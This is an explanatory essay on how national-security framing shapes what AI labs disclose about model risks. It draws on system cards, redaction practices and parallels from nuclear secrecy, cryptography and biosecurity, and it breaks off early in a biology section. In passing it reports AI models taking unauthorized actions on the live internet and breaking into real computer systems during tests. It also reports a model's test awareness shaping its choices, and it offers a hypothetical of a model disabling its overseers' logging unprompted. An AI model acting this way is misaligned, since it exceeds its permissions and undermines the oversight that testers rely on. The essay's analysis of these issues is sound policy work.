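# How national-security framing changes what AI labs disclose about model risks

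## What AI labs publish about dangerous capabilities

Frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, test their models for abilities that could help someone cause severe harm, such as breaking into computer networks or making a biological weapon. They publish some of the results. Governments increasingly treat these abilities as matters of national security, and the labs now sell to the military, give their models to government testers, and can be subject to export rules.

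National-security framing means treating a model risk chiefly as a threat to the state from adversaries, which security agencies should handle under security rules. The same risk can also be described as a product defect or as a lab losing control of its own system. The description that prevails may affect what labs tell the public. A lab might withhold a finding, present it differently or overstate it, and all of these are hard to recognize without knowing what labs normally publish.

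### From a test score to a published judgment

AI labs publish results from evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. In September 2026, for example, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a result for a new model it released in two configurations. Claude Fable 5.1 is for everyone and has safeguards that block risky work in biology and hacking. Claude Mythos 5.1 is the same model with looser safeguards, for vetted users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of illustrated multiple-choice questions from the biosecurity group SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety. Experts who took the test averaged 0.221.

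Such scores depend on which version of the model is tested and on the test software. For several of its biology scores, Anthropic used an earlier "helpful-only" version of the model, without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, because a model that declines to answer scores below its real ability. Anthropic had also just updated the test software. On the old software, Opus 5 scored 0.59 and the older Mythos 5 scored 0.56; on the new software, Opus 5 scored 0.55 and Mythos 5 scored 0.59. Anthropic does not consider these differences meaningful, and they hardly matter when both models score far above the expert average of 0.221.

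A high score is hard to interpret because it shows that the model answers virology questions well, not that a person could use it to make a weapon. Anthropic therefore considered it alongside other evidence. On two long tasks in planning how to obtain a pathogen, the model scored 0.81 and 0.87, just above the 0.80 that Anthropic treats as notable. On a test of designing DNA fragments that evade gene-synthesis companies' screening, it met every criterion for only 1 of 10 pathogens. Biologists who tried to plan attacks with its help gave it a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 2 means that it saves an expert a meaningful amount of time, and one chemist gave it 0.

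Anthropic uses this evidence to decide whether the model has crossed a threshold it calls CB-1, which means the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. In the body of the card, Anthropic concludes that the model "may cross" the threshold and explains that, as a precaution, it treats such models as having crossed it. In the executive summary, it writes that the model "has CB-1 capabilities", though it adds that it holds its judgment on these weapons with some uncertainty. The safeguards are the same either way, but the finding is firmer in the summary than in the body.

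Outsiders can dispute this step, but they have few clear standards to hold the lab to. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews these documents at length, agreed that the successor model had not reached the next biology threshold, but asked in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) what higher number would have counted as reaching it. He rejected outright Anthropic's decision that the model had not crossed the threshold for automated AI research. Days earlier, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had estimated that AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3.

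### Cards, reports and frameworks

When a lab releases a model, it publishes a system card describing the model's tests, risks and safeguards. A risk report assesses the overall danger from a lab's models together. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, including some models that it uses only internally. These documents can contain unwelcome findings. In the August 2026 report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" and discussed an unreleased "Model 2" that appeared stronger than anything it sold, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

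Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a safety framework, a standing policy that sets out which dangers a lab will test for and what it will do when a model reaches a given level of ability. OpenAI has its Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks that companies had published by December 2025. Labs wrote the first frameworks voluntarily, but according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, such frameworks have since served as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union.

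Most frameworks cover a short list of dangers. Labs often group chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together as CBRN, and ask whether a model would help someone build or use one. For cyber, or hacking, they ask whether the model could find and exploit software flaws, or run an attack by itself. Automated AI research means models doing the work of the people who build models, which could make every other danger arrive faster. Loss of control, or misalignment, covers a model that pursues goals its makers did not intend, perhaps while hiding this.

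Biological weapons, hacking and automated AI research were the most common of these capabilities in METR's comparison. Google DeepMind, Naver and xAI listed misalignment or loss of control as a separate category, while Meta, Amazon and G42 did not. The lists also change between versions. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy covered CBRN weapons, automated research and cyber operations. Version 3.4 has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, automated research and misaligned models. It no longer has thresholds for nuclear weapons or hacking, although the September system card still has a long chapter on hacking.

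In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the same twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The researchers found many commitments so vague that an outsider would struggle to tell whether a company had kept them. An outsider will therefore often struggle to tell whether a company that doesn't publish a test result has broken a commitment.

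### Who receives which version

The public gets the system card and a redacted risk report. Anthropic's policy gives four examples of reasons to redact: legal compliance, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy. The company commits to disclosing that each redaction exists and to trying to give a brief reason for it. The full report goes to at least 200 employees, the board, and the trust that helps oversee the company.

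Anthropic has given outside researchers at METR access to internal material while keeping some control over what they publish. For METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked solely from the internal version of the August report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or cut any part of it, but cut nothing. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) then announced that a METR team would have access like an employee's. The first large result of that arrangement was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It records that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had secured the right to disclose that the evidence was redacted.

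Customers receive access to a model's capabilities more than information about them. Anyone can use the version with strong safeguards, and Anthropic invites organizations in security or biomedical research to apply for the other version (*Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Rival labs can read what the public reads, and some redactions are meant to keep them from reading more.

Governments may get the model itself to test. The main American tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a civilian body that began as the US AI Safety Institute and had become CAISSI by late November 2026. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* says the center makes voluntary agreements with developers, leads unclassified tests for risks to national security and works with defense and intelligence agencies. The United Kingdom's AI Security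 Institute (UK AISI) does similar work for the British government. It can also publish its own findings. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recounts that UK AISI reported in August 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests.

Other American agencies matter for reasons besides testing. The National Security Agency (NSA) spies on foreign communications and protects the government's own. The Commerce Department controls exports. In June 2026, its controls led Anthropic to suspend two models for almost three weeks, according to a notice in Claude's instructions that Willison (2026) reproduced. The Defense Department (the Pentagon) buys AI systems from the labs.

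Legislators have no standing access of this kind, so they write letters. After Anthropic reported in July 2026 that its models had broken into real computer systems during tests, the office of Rep. Casar, a Democrat in the US House of Representatives, sent the company questions. A follow-up letter lists the questions Anthropic had not fully answered, including whether the three incidents it had found in 141,006 test runs were the only ones.

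### Why detail helps both sides

An ability is dual-use when it serves both protection and attack. For example, finding a flaw in a program is the first step in both repairing and exploiting it. Anthropic lets any user ask Fable 5.1 to look for flaws in source code, while the model's safeguards block other hacking tasks.

In one biology exercise in the September card, teams of biologists, each including a specialist in language models, had 16 hours to plan a defense against an imaginary engineered crop fungus. Graders could not reliably tell the teams with plant-disease specialists from the teams without, and seven of nine participants thought the task impossible without the model. Although the work was purely protective, Anthropic counted it as evidence about weapons, because a model that can stand in for a missing expert on defense might also do so on attack.

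Published findings can also help both defenders and attackers, to varying degrees. A synthesis company can use the finding that Mythos 5.1 defeated every DNA-screening criterion for one pathogen in ten, but an attacker would gain little from it. Publishing the successful design would let the company see exactly which gap to close, but it would also expose that gap to the attacker. The test questions, prompts and model transcripts reveal more than the score but less than the design, and other scientists need them to check the result. A lab that withholds them may be acting responsibly, but readers then have to take its result on trust.

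### What calling something a security matter does

*Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, sets out the political science theory of securitization, which describes what happens when an issue is labeled a security matter. In this theory, someone with standing declares that something people value, such as the state, faces a threat to its existence, and asks for measures outside the normal rules of politics. The attempt succeeds if the relevant audience accepts the declaration. Secrecy or emergency powers that would otherwise need defending then seem reasonable. The theory concerns how people come to handle an issue, not whether the threat is real, so describing a danger as securitized does not debunk it.

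For AI, the theory suggests paying as much attention to the measures taken as to how risks are described. The public expects to hear about a hacking ability if a lab describes it as a fault in its product. But closed testing and classified results become easier to justify once officials and the public accept the ability as a weapon that an enemy could steal.

Security language can also support disclosure. In *The Hidden AI Frontier*, Delaney and Acharya (2025) called labs' unreleased models "the crown jewels that adversaries desperately want to steal" and argued that the US government should require labs to reveal more about those models and how they use them. The disclosure they proposed would mainly inform the government. A security framing can thus increase what the government learns while telling the public little, which is one reason to ask who received any given disclosure.

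### Withholding, reframing and amplifying

A hypothetical case helps distinguish three things a lab can do to a finding. Testers run a model in 40 simulated company networks with no active defenders. It takes full control of 12 without human help. In 3 of those 12 runs, it also turns off the logging that testers use to observe it, though nobody asked it to. A plain report would include all of these details.

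A lab withholds information when it keeps a finding, or the detail needed to check it, from the public. For example, it might write, "We tested the model's hacking ability and consider our safeguards sufficient." That statement may be true, but it leaves out the detail readers would need to check it.

A lab reframes a finding when it publishes it but changes which risk it supposedly shows, or whom it supposedly endangers. For example, a lab might write, "The model took over 12 of 40 networks and can disable monitoring. In the hands of a hostile state this would be a serious threat, so we are limiting access to trusted defenders." The lab still reports the numbers. But the model turned off its own overseers' logging unprompted, which is a sign that the lab may not control it, and readers now see only the risk that a foreign government might misuse it.

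Amplifying a finding means presenting it as more alarming or more certain than the evidence supports. For example, the claim that "the model can take over corporate networks on its own" omits the 28 failures and the absence of defenders.

These terms describe what happens to a finding and don't judge the lab's motive. A lab may be right to withhold a working attack, for example. Amplification is the hardest to establish because it requires some independent idea of what the evidence supports, and outsiders can't check a lab's claim of a grave threat if it withholds the numbers. The Mythos 5.1 summary leans slightly toward amplification because it uses "has" where the results use "may". The most likely explanation is that the qualification was lost when the results were shortened into a summary.

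### One blank, several causes

Readers can often tell that something is missing from a model card, but seldom why. Anthropic's September card gives two innocent reasons for leaving out a test. The company may skip laborious tests on models that do not advance the frontier, because the results are unlikely to change its assessment. It also plans to drop the DNA-screening test because it now doubts that a design that passes would work in a laboratory. Someone who reads only a later card might notice that a weapons test is gone and suspect that the government was involved. The card would look the same if a lab had rushed to release a model before finishing the test.

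Labs also leave gaps in what they publish where security plays no obvious role. In the card for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic reported that in 43 percent of its audit transcripts the model's awareness of being tested seemed to shape a real choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) complained that the company gave little or no estimate of how the model's behavior changed as a result. Anthropic may not have measured the change, or it may have left the figure out.

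The reasons labs give for redactions do not always show which concern motivated a particular cut. In its sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, Anthropic explained that it had cut text either because it would increase the risk of misuse or because it was commercially sensitive, so either reason could explain any single cut. The company's other risk report from that month lists an item called "[Appendix redacted]" between an appendix on protection levels and one on the security of model weights, the files that constitute a trained model. The item's position suggests its subject, but the contents page contains no other information about it. The reason offered for the large redactions in METR's study, withholding information that could accelerate other developers, is primarily commercial but could also appeal to someone worried about a foreign rival.

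The newer promise to justify each redaction should help, but its categories are broad. "Legal compliance" in Anthropic's policy covers export controls, national security restrictions and contracts with third parties, so a passage cut at an intelligence agency's request could carry the same label as one cut to honor an agreement with a supplier. The justifications also come from the lab itself, which has an interest in how its motives are seen. Mowshowitz said the August report improved his opinion of Anthropic, provided that ["we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it"](Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*).

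People who have read both the public and nonpublic versions of a report are best placed to assess its redactions. METR's reviewers of the February report saw five passages that the public did not, and tried to mark where their conclusions drew on nonpublic evidence. Anthropic's policy requires outside reviewers to keep national-security matters confidential, so a reviewer may publish disagreement with the stated reason for a redaction but still not be free to disclose the real reason.

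## Information the law makes secret: nuclear weapons and cryptography

A lab mostly decides for itself what to leave out of a system card, but in a few fields the law can require secrecy. Nuclear weapons are the clearest American example, because a person who works out part of a bomb design alone, from public sources, may still break the law by telling someone else. Cryptography, the science of making and breaking codes, nearly came under similar restrictions in the late 1970s, but its researchers now publish attacks on ciphers openly.

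### Secret by decision and secret from the start

Most classified information is secret because an official decided to classify it. The president defines the eligible kinds of information by executive order, and an authorized official must judge that a particular fact or document fits. The government must also own or control the information.

Congress set up a different system for nuclear weapons in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which created a category called Restricted Data. The current definition, in the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data*, covers all information about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (such as plutonium and enriched uranium) and the use of that material to produce energy. As Quist explains in *Security Classification of Information*, anything that fits the definition is Restricted Data from the moment it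 exists, and officials' only power is to release it. Lawyers call such information "born classified". It includes information the government does not own. A private citizen may lawfully create Restricted Data but may not pass it to anyone without authorization, and could lose the right to possess it for lack of a security clearance.

The Energy Department's rules now soften this. Under eCFR's *Determining if Information is RD, FRD, or TFNI*, the department restricts new information only if it fits the definition and its release is reasonably likely to cause "undue risk to the common defense and security". Only the Secretary of Energy or the deputy can decide to restrict information that a private party has produced, and the decision must be in writing. According to FindLaw's *Code of Federal Regulations Title 10. Energy § 10.1045.90*, the department must then announce the decision in the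 Federal Register, but it need not give details. Quist dates the first such decision to June 2001, when the secretary restricted information about a private method of separating isotopes with lasers. The rules don't fully match the statute, and Quist doubted that the act gives officials as much discretion as an earlier version of the rules did.

The government has rarely needed a court to enforce these secrecy rules. In 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission asked *Scientific American* to cut parts of an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe. The magazine removed several sentences and destroyed the printing plates for them, along with 3,000 copies it had already printed. In the 1960s, four companies stopped private research on enriching uranium with gas centrifuges at the commission's request.

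*AI “Born Secret”?*, from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, argues that a model that gives instructions for making a nuclear bomb may be communicating Restricted Data, even if it pieced them together from public sources. No court has ruled on this. If the argument is right, a lab that found this ability in its own model could not lawfully publish the evidence and might be unable to show it to most of its staff.

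### What the physicists' silence achieved

There is a good case for this kind of secrecy, and some scientists made it before the government imposed any. After German chemists split the uranium nucleus in 1938, the physicist Leo Szilard tried to persuade colleagues in America, Britain and France to stop publishing on fission. He failed in 1939, but by June 1940 a committee of American scientists was reviewing fission papers before publication. It sent the sensitive ones to a few researchers and promised to print them later with their original dates, so that nobody would lose credit for a discovery.

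One of the papers they held back indicated that graphite, a form of carbon, would work very well as a reactor's moderator, the material that slows neutrons without absorbing too many of them. German scientists got similar measurements wrong and turned to heavy water, but they never obtained enough of it. Quist thinks the German program might have gone quite differently if its scientists had read the American result. This is one of the strongest examples in favor of secrecy, because the withheld finding was specific and the enemy needed it.

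But the lack of publications also revealed that the research was secret. In early 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov looked through American and British journals and found nothing on fission. Enrico Fermi, Szilard and other leading physicists had stopped publishing. He concluded that the Americans had made the subject secret and wrote to Stalin urging him to build a uranium bomb without delay. The House Committee on Government Operations recounted the episode in *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980). A nuclear result missing from a system card could likewise lead a careful reader to suspect secrecy, although a card can lack a result for many more ordinary reasons.

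### The *Progressive* case

The government has gone to court only once to stop a private party that refused to keep Restricted Data secret. In 1979 *The Progressive*, a Wisconsin magazine, planned to print an article by the freelance writer Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. The media lawyer James Goodale pointed out in *‘Born Classified’* (March 1979) that, under the government's theory, it had to show only that the article fit the definition of Restricted Data and that the magazine published with the knowledge the statute specifies. It did not have to show that anyone had classified the information or leaked it.

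On March 26, 1979, Judge Robert Warren issued a preliminary injunction, which barred publication while the case went on. American courts almost never block a publication in advance, but Warren thought this article threatened grave and irreparable harm to the country. The magazine asked him to reconsider, arguing in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979) that the article's three key concepts (separate stages, compression and radiation coupling) were already in the public domain, so the injunction could not keep them from other countries. Warren refused to lift the injunction.

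The case ended that September, when a newspaper in Madison printed a letter by Charles Hansen, an amateur student of nuclear weapons, with much the same information. Because the information was now public, the government dropped the suit. No appeals court ruled on whether Congress may make a private person's own ideas secret from birth, and the question is still open. In a settlement a year later, the two sides released about 95 percent of the secret court papers. The magazine paid its own legal costs of roughly $250,000. An editor or a lab's lawyer can reasonably conclude that the government might lose a similar case, but that fighting it would be expensive.

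A judge who hears such a case has to weigh claims of harm that the public cannot see. The House committee retold a story from the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the government tried to stop newspapers from printing a classified history of the Vietnam War. The press critic Ben Bagdikian, who had worked on the *Washington Post*'s defense, recalled that officials brought their gravest example of harm, a decoded North Vietnamese message, to the judge's chambers in a briefcase chained to a courier's wrist. *Post* reporter George Wilson thought he recognized the message, and found the identical text in a volume of Senate hearings that the government had published in 1968. Officials had tried to keep reporters out of the room, and if they had succeeded, their claim might well have gone unanswered.

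### How cryptographers kept the right to publish

The NSA had a near-monopoly on cryptography until the 1970s, when banks and computer companies began to need their own codes and university researchers began studying the subject. In April 1977, two NSA officials visited the National Science Foundation, which funded some of this research, and suggested that a presidential directive gave their agency control over all cryptographic work. The foundation had already looked into a similar claim and found no such rule. According to one official's notes of the meeting, the visitors remarked that they "would have to get a law passed".

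US export rules required a license to send abroad technical data about items on a munitions list, which included devices for encoding and decoding. Publishing a paper might count as exporting it, since foreigners read scientific journals. In July 1977, an NSA employee named Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, whose members were about to discuss cryptography papers at a conference, and warned that they could be breaking the law. The Senate Intelligence Committee later concluded that Meyer had written on his own initiative.

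His letter still had an effect. Ronald Rivest and two colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had offered a free copy of their paper on a new cipher, now known as RSA, to anyone who sent in an envelope. According to Steven Levy's history *Crypto* (2001), they delayed the mailing for months while lawyers considered the threat. At Stanford, Martin Hellman presented his students' work at the conference himself to spare them the legal risk.

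The Justice Department's own lawyers thought the threat was partly empty. In May 1978, they advised the White House that the export rules were unconstitutional insofar as they required researchers to get permission before disclosing their ideas about cryptography. A narrower requirement to submit papers for review might be lawful, they added, if it came with precise guidelines and procedural safeguards. But neither the department nor the president's science adviser published the opinion, and it came out only when a House subcommittee put it into the record in 1980. For almost two years, then, researchers had to guess at a legal risk about which the government already held a reassuring opinion. (The NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, testified that he disagreed with it.)

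The NSA had more legal power over patent applications. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the head of a defense agency who believes that disclosing an invention would be "detrimental to the national security" can have the Patent Office impose a secrecy order, which blocks the patent and forbids the inventor to discuss the invention. In 1978, the NSA obtained orders against George Davida, a professor in Milwaukee who had designed a cipher device, and against Carl Nicolai and three others, who had invented a scrambler for radio conversations. Davida's material turned out to have been published already. Inman called the Davida order a bureaucratic error by middle managers and set up a higher-level review. He had approved the Nicolai order himself after his reviewers disagreed, reasoning that in doubtful cases "we should err on the side of national security".

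Inman also observed that no secrecy order could have applied to Davida if he had simply published in a journal. He told *Science* magazine that he wanted to discuss possible arrangements between "that's classified" and "that's academic freedom". The magazine understood him to want powers like those the Atomic Energy Commission had held over nuclear research. Congress never granted him such powers. The House Committee on Government Operations found not a "shred of evidence" that private ideas in cryptography were born classified, and was uneasy about the talks Inman had begun with academics. It complained that the academics involved had accepted on faith that open research posed threats that nobody would specify to them.

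In early 1981, that group recommended that authors voluntarily send their manuscripts to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask for changes, and the authors were free to refuse. Davida, a member, dissented. Before the arrangement began, the agency had sometimes told people who sent it papers, in the committee's paraphrase, "We'd rather you didn't publish this, but we can't tell you why."

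Open cryptography flourished over the following decade, so the review can't have suppressed very much of it. It is harder to know how many papers the review altered, because an author could drop a passage without anyone knowing. In 1989, in a case that became public, Xerox submitted a paper by its researcher Ralph Merkle on two fast ciphers, and the agency asked the company not to publish it. Xerox agreed; as a large government contractor, it was evidently less free to refuse than a tenured professor. But a copy was already circulating among reviewers, and the programmer John Gilmore obtained it and posted it online.

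Meanwhile, researchers largely won the wider dispute over whether to restrict open science to keep it from the Soviet Union. In 1982, a National Academy of Sciences panel chaired by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell, reported that the Soviets were acquiring a good deal of American technology but that very little of the damage came from open scientific communication. The panel recommended leaving most university research unrestricted. President Reagan adopted much of this approach in National Security Decision Directive 189, issued in September 1985. Under the directive, the results of federally funded fundamental research should stay unrestricted as far as possible, and where security requires control, the government should formally classify the research rather than discourage researchers from publishing unclassified work.

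The directive would do little for an AI lab, though. It defines fundamental research as work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, as distinct from proprietary research. A company's private tests of its own unreleased model look much more like proprietary research. The directive also doesn't override statutes such as the export laws and the Atomic Energy Act.

Disclosure in cryptography has changed greatly since 1977. In July 2026, Anthropic announced that one of its researchers, working with the Claude Mythos Preview model, had found an attack that halves the effective key size of HAWK, a candidate for a new digital signature standard. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses*, the company published the full technical details and working demonstration code. The attack did not endanger any system in use, which made the decision to publish easier, but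 it is the sort of result that Meyer's letter had warned people not to discuss.

### What secrecy orders did to later inventions

The economist Daniel Gross measured some of the harms of secrecy in *The Consequences of Invention Secrecy* (2019). During the Second World War, the US Patent Office issued secrecy orders on more than 11,000 patent applications, many of them in radar, electronics and synthetic materials, and lifted nearly all the orders when the war ended. Gross compared these inventions with others from the period that received no secrecy order, and tracked what companies and later inventors did.

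He found that companies under secrecy orders shifted their patenting away from the affected fields. The orders also held back commercial use of the inventions, and fewer later inventions built on them. But they do seem to have kept the technology largely out of public view while they were in force. The comparison is imperfect because officials picked the inventions they thought most useful in war, and these may have differed from the rest in ways that also affected their later history. Still, it is better evidence than an anecdote, and it suggests a loss that goes unnoticed at the time, because the people who would have built on a finding never knew of it and so cannot object.

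Secrecy can also outlast its purpose. The Air Force once classified a type of radar-absorbing tile so strictly that the manufacturer had 27,000 pounds of scrap it could not easily destroy. The Air Force declassified the tiles in September 1970, but the secrecy order on the patent application stayed in force until February 1975. Inventors had little recourse. The House Committee on Government Operations reported that, by 1980, no court had ever reviewed whether a secrecy order was justified, and inventors had filed only 29 administrative claims for compensation since 1945, about one for every thousand orders requested.

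### The unexplained seeds

Officials can also do damage by failing to explain a harmless choice. In 2000, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adopted a set of elliptic curves, the mathematical objects used in a common kind of digital signature called ECDSA. Much of the web's security depends on these curves. Each one is generated from an arbitrary number called a "seed". A scrambling function called a hash turns the seed into an output that fixes part of the curve's equation. Since nobody can predict the output, nobody should be able to design a seed that produces a particular curve. But the NSA had supplied the seeds "with no explanation or justification", according to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026).

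Some people suspected that the NSA knew of a rare weakness in certain curves and had tried seeds until one produced a weak curve. In 2017 the cryptographers Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange described how this could work if the agency could choose among about 2<sup>70</sup> seeds. Most specialists thought it very unlikely that the agency had done this. But there was some reason for distrust. As Cook notes in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* (2026), the NSA had put a backdoor, a deliberate hidden weakness, into another standard, a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG.

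The usual story was that Jerry Solinas, an NSA mathematician, made the seeds for NIST's elliptic curves in 1997 by hashing a joke, something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". *Bounty to Recover NIST's Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Schneier, 2023) reports that he tried to reconstruct the seeds so that NIST could show that they had an innocent origin, but he had forgotten the phrase. Solinas died in 2023, and that year the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda offered a reward for the phrase.

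Researchers at Anthropic claimed it in October 2026 with the help of the company's Claude model. The seeds came from drand48, an ordinary random number generator, and not from a joke. Someone had started the generator from the computer's clock and tested its output 20 bytes at a time until a batch gave a valid curve. The seed for P-256, one of the most widely used curves, was the 1,842nd tried in a run that began at 01:52:34 Universal Time on August 16, 1997.

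In *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, Valsorda (2026) reports that he wrote his own version of the program and got the same seeds. He also calculated how many options the NSA would have had if it had tried to cheat. Two years contain about 63 million seconds, which gives roughly 2<sup>26</sup> possible starting times. If the agency could also have picked any of the first 16 suitable curves from each start, it would have had around 2<sup>30</sup> options, about a trillionth of what Bernstein and Lange's method needed. The procedure yields about twice as many valid seeds as the agency published. Valsorda does not know why it skipped the rest, but his calculation allows for skipped seeds.

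People doubted a sound standard for about 26 years because a one-sentence explanation was missing. Valsorda says the speculation harmed confidence in robust systems. Nothing suggests the explanation was ever sensitive, and most likely nobody wrote it down. An AI lab that withholds a result could at least record its reasons at the time, even if it can't publish them for years.

### A nuclear test that the lab cannot grade

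The secrecy of Restricted Data complicates an AI lab's efforts to test whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon. An expert has to ask the model for weapons information and judge whether its answers are right, and the people who know the right answers mostly hold clearances. If one of them told an engineer without a clearance that the model had got an unpublished detail of a bomb right, the confirmation could itself disclose Restricted Data.

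Anthropic therefore took the problem to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains the American nuclear stockpile. Starting in April 2024, the agency's specialists red-teamed Claude 3 Sonnet, and later Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by trying to make the models misbehave. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*. The company did not publish the findings but planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organizations.

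After a year of this testing, the NNSA and Anthropic began to build a safeguard, described in *NNSA teams up with AI company* (Salem, 2025). The NNSA used what it had learned to write a list of risk indicators, signs that distinguish a worrying conversation about weapons from a harmless one about nuclear power, medicine or policy. It prepared the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to receive it. Anthropic then used the list to build a classifier, a program that labels conversations much as a spam filter labels email.

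Checking the classifier was difficult because the NNSA could not share its secrets and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, so they used invented conversations. Anthropic generated hundreds of concerning and benign prompts from examples the agency provided, ran the classifier on them and sent the results to the NNSA. The agency confirmed that the classifier's scores matched the expected labels. Anthropic then refined the classifier based on the agency's comments and repeated the process.

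Anthropic reported that in preliminary testing the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the weapons queries, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labeled 96.2 percent of all prompts correctly. CDO Magazine gives the number of prompts as 300. Together these figures imply that roughly 220 prompts were harmful and 80 were benign, whereas questions about nuclear weapons are rare in real traffic. A classifier that wrongly flags 2 or 3 percent of benign prompts could also flag none in a sample of 80. If only one conversation in 10,000 were dangerous and the classifier wrongly flagged 1 percent of the others, it would raise about a hundred false alarms for every correct one.

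Anthropic found false alarms when it tried the classifier on a portion of Claude's real traffic. During a period of news about nuclear weapons in the Middle East, the classifier flagged people who were only discussing events. A further step, which summarizes several flagged conversations together, identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught test prompts from Anthropic's red team, whose members did not know it was running. The company presents both results as signs that the system works in practice, but it gives no error rates for real traffic.

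Outsiders can check very little of this because they don't have the indicator list, the test prompts or the NNSA's comments. More seriously, nobody has published what the agency found in its year of red-teaming. The 96 percent figure measures how well a program reproduces labels that the agency approved, so it doesn't show whether Claude alarmed the government's experts.

Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a specialist in nuclear safety, suspects the latter. In the institute's *Anthropic Has a Plan*, she calls the project "security theater" and argues that a model never given access to nuclear secrets has none to reveal. Her argument is weaker than it appears, because Morland had no access to secrets either and still assembled enough from open sources for the government to take him to court. A model that has read far more than Morland might do the same. Only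 people with access to the NNSA's results can say whether Claude could.

Some of this secrecy is easy to defend. Anyone who had the indicator list could learn to phrase questions to avoid it, and the agency's most successful prompts might amount to a set of instructions. Publishing a one-sentence judgment of whether the tested models offered more help than a good physics library seems less dangerous, although an adversary would learn from a "yes" that the effort was worth making. The same difficulty now extends to hacking, where the US government uses a classified benchmark. The NNSA currently both supplies the list of dangers and judges whether the classifier has caught them. A second team with clearances could test the classifier with its own prompts and publish only whether it agreed with the NNSA.

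## Redacting research findings in biology

Biology has no equivalent of Restricted Data. A scientist who learns something dangerous about a virus can usually send it to a journal, and an official who objects can do little except ask for changes, which the scientist, the journal's editors and the official then negotiate. Until 2013 these negotiations nearly always ended in full publication. Casadevall, Enquist, Imperiale and colleagues (2013), in *Redaction of Sensitive Data in the Publication of Dual Use Research of Concern*, knew of no earlier life sciences paper that a journal had redacted for security reasons.

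### The milk paper

In 2005, Stanford management science professor Lawrence Wein and his graduate student Yifan Liu modeled a terrorist attack on the American milk supply with botulinum toxin, an extremely potent poison. They also recommended defenses, such as testing all milk before delivery. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* planned to publish the paper on May 25.

Stewart Simonson, an assistant secretary at the US health department, wrote to Bruce Alberts, the academy's president, that the paper was a "roadmap for terrorists", and the department urged the academy to keep the data secret, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. Wein told CBS News that he had already sent the paper to another official at the department, who had asked to see it, and that when he got no reply, he assumed there was no problem.

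The academy delayed publication for four weeks while it talked with the government. It then printed the paper "as originally accepted", The Scientist reported. Alberts argued in an editorial that the article contained nothing important that terrorists could not already find on the web, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Study Shows How Terrorists Could Use Milk to Kill*. BioEd Online reported that Simonson was still critical.

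The department had asked for secrecy, but the delay had a different benefit. During the talks, the academy learned that pasteurization had improved since the terrorist attacks of 2001, so the country may have been safer than Wein and Liu had estimated. Wein thought the academy had been right to wait and listen.

### Two bird flu papers and an advisory board

The next dispute was much harder to resolve. In 2011, Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin separately altered H5N1, a bird flu virus, so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as stand-ins for people. H5N1 rarely infected people, but it had killed more than half of the patients known to have caught it. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

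US officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) to review both papers. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* explains that the board could recommend changes but had no legal authority to require them. In 2005, the board had reviewed papers on reconstructing the 1918 flu virus and supported open publication.

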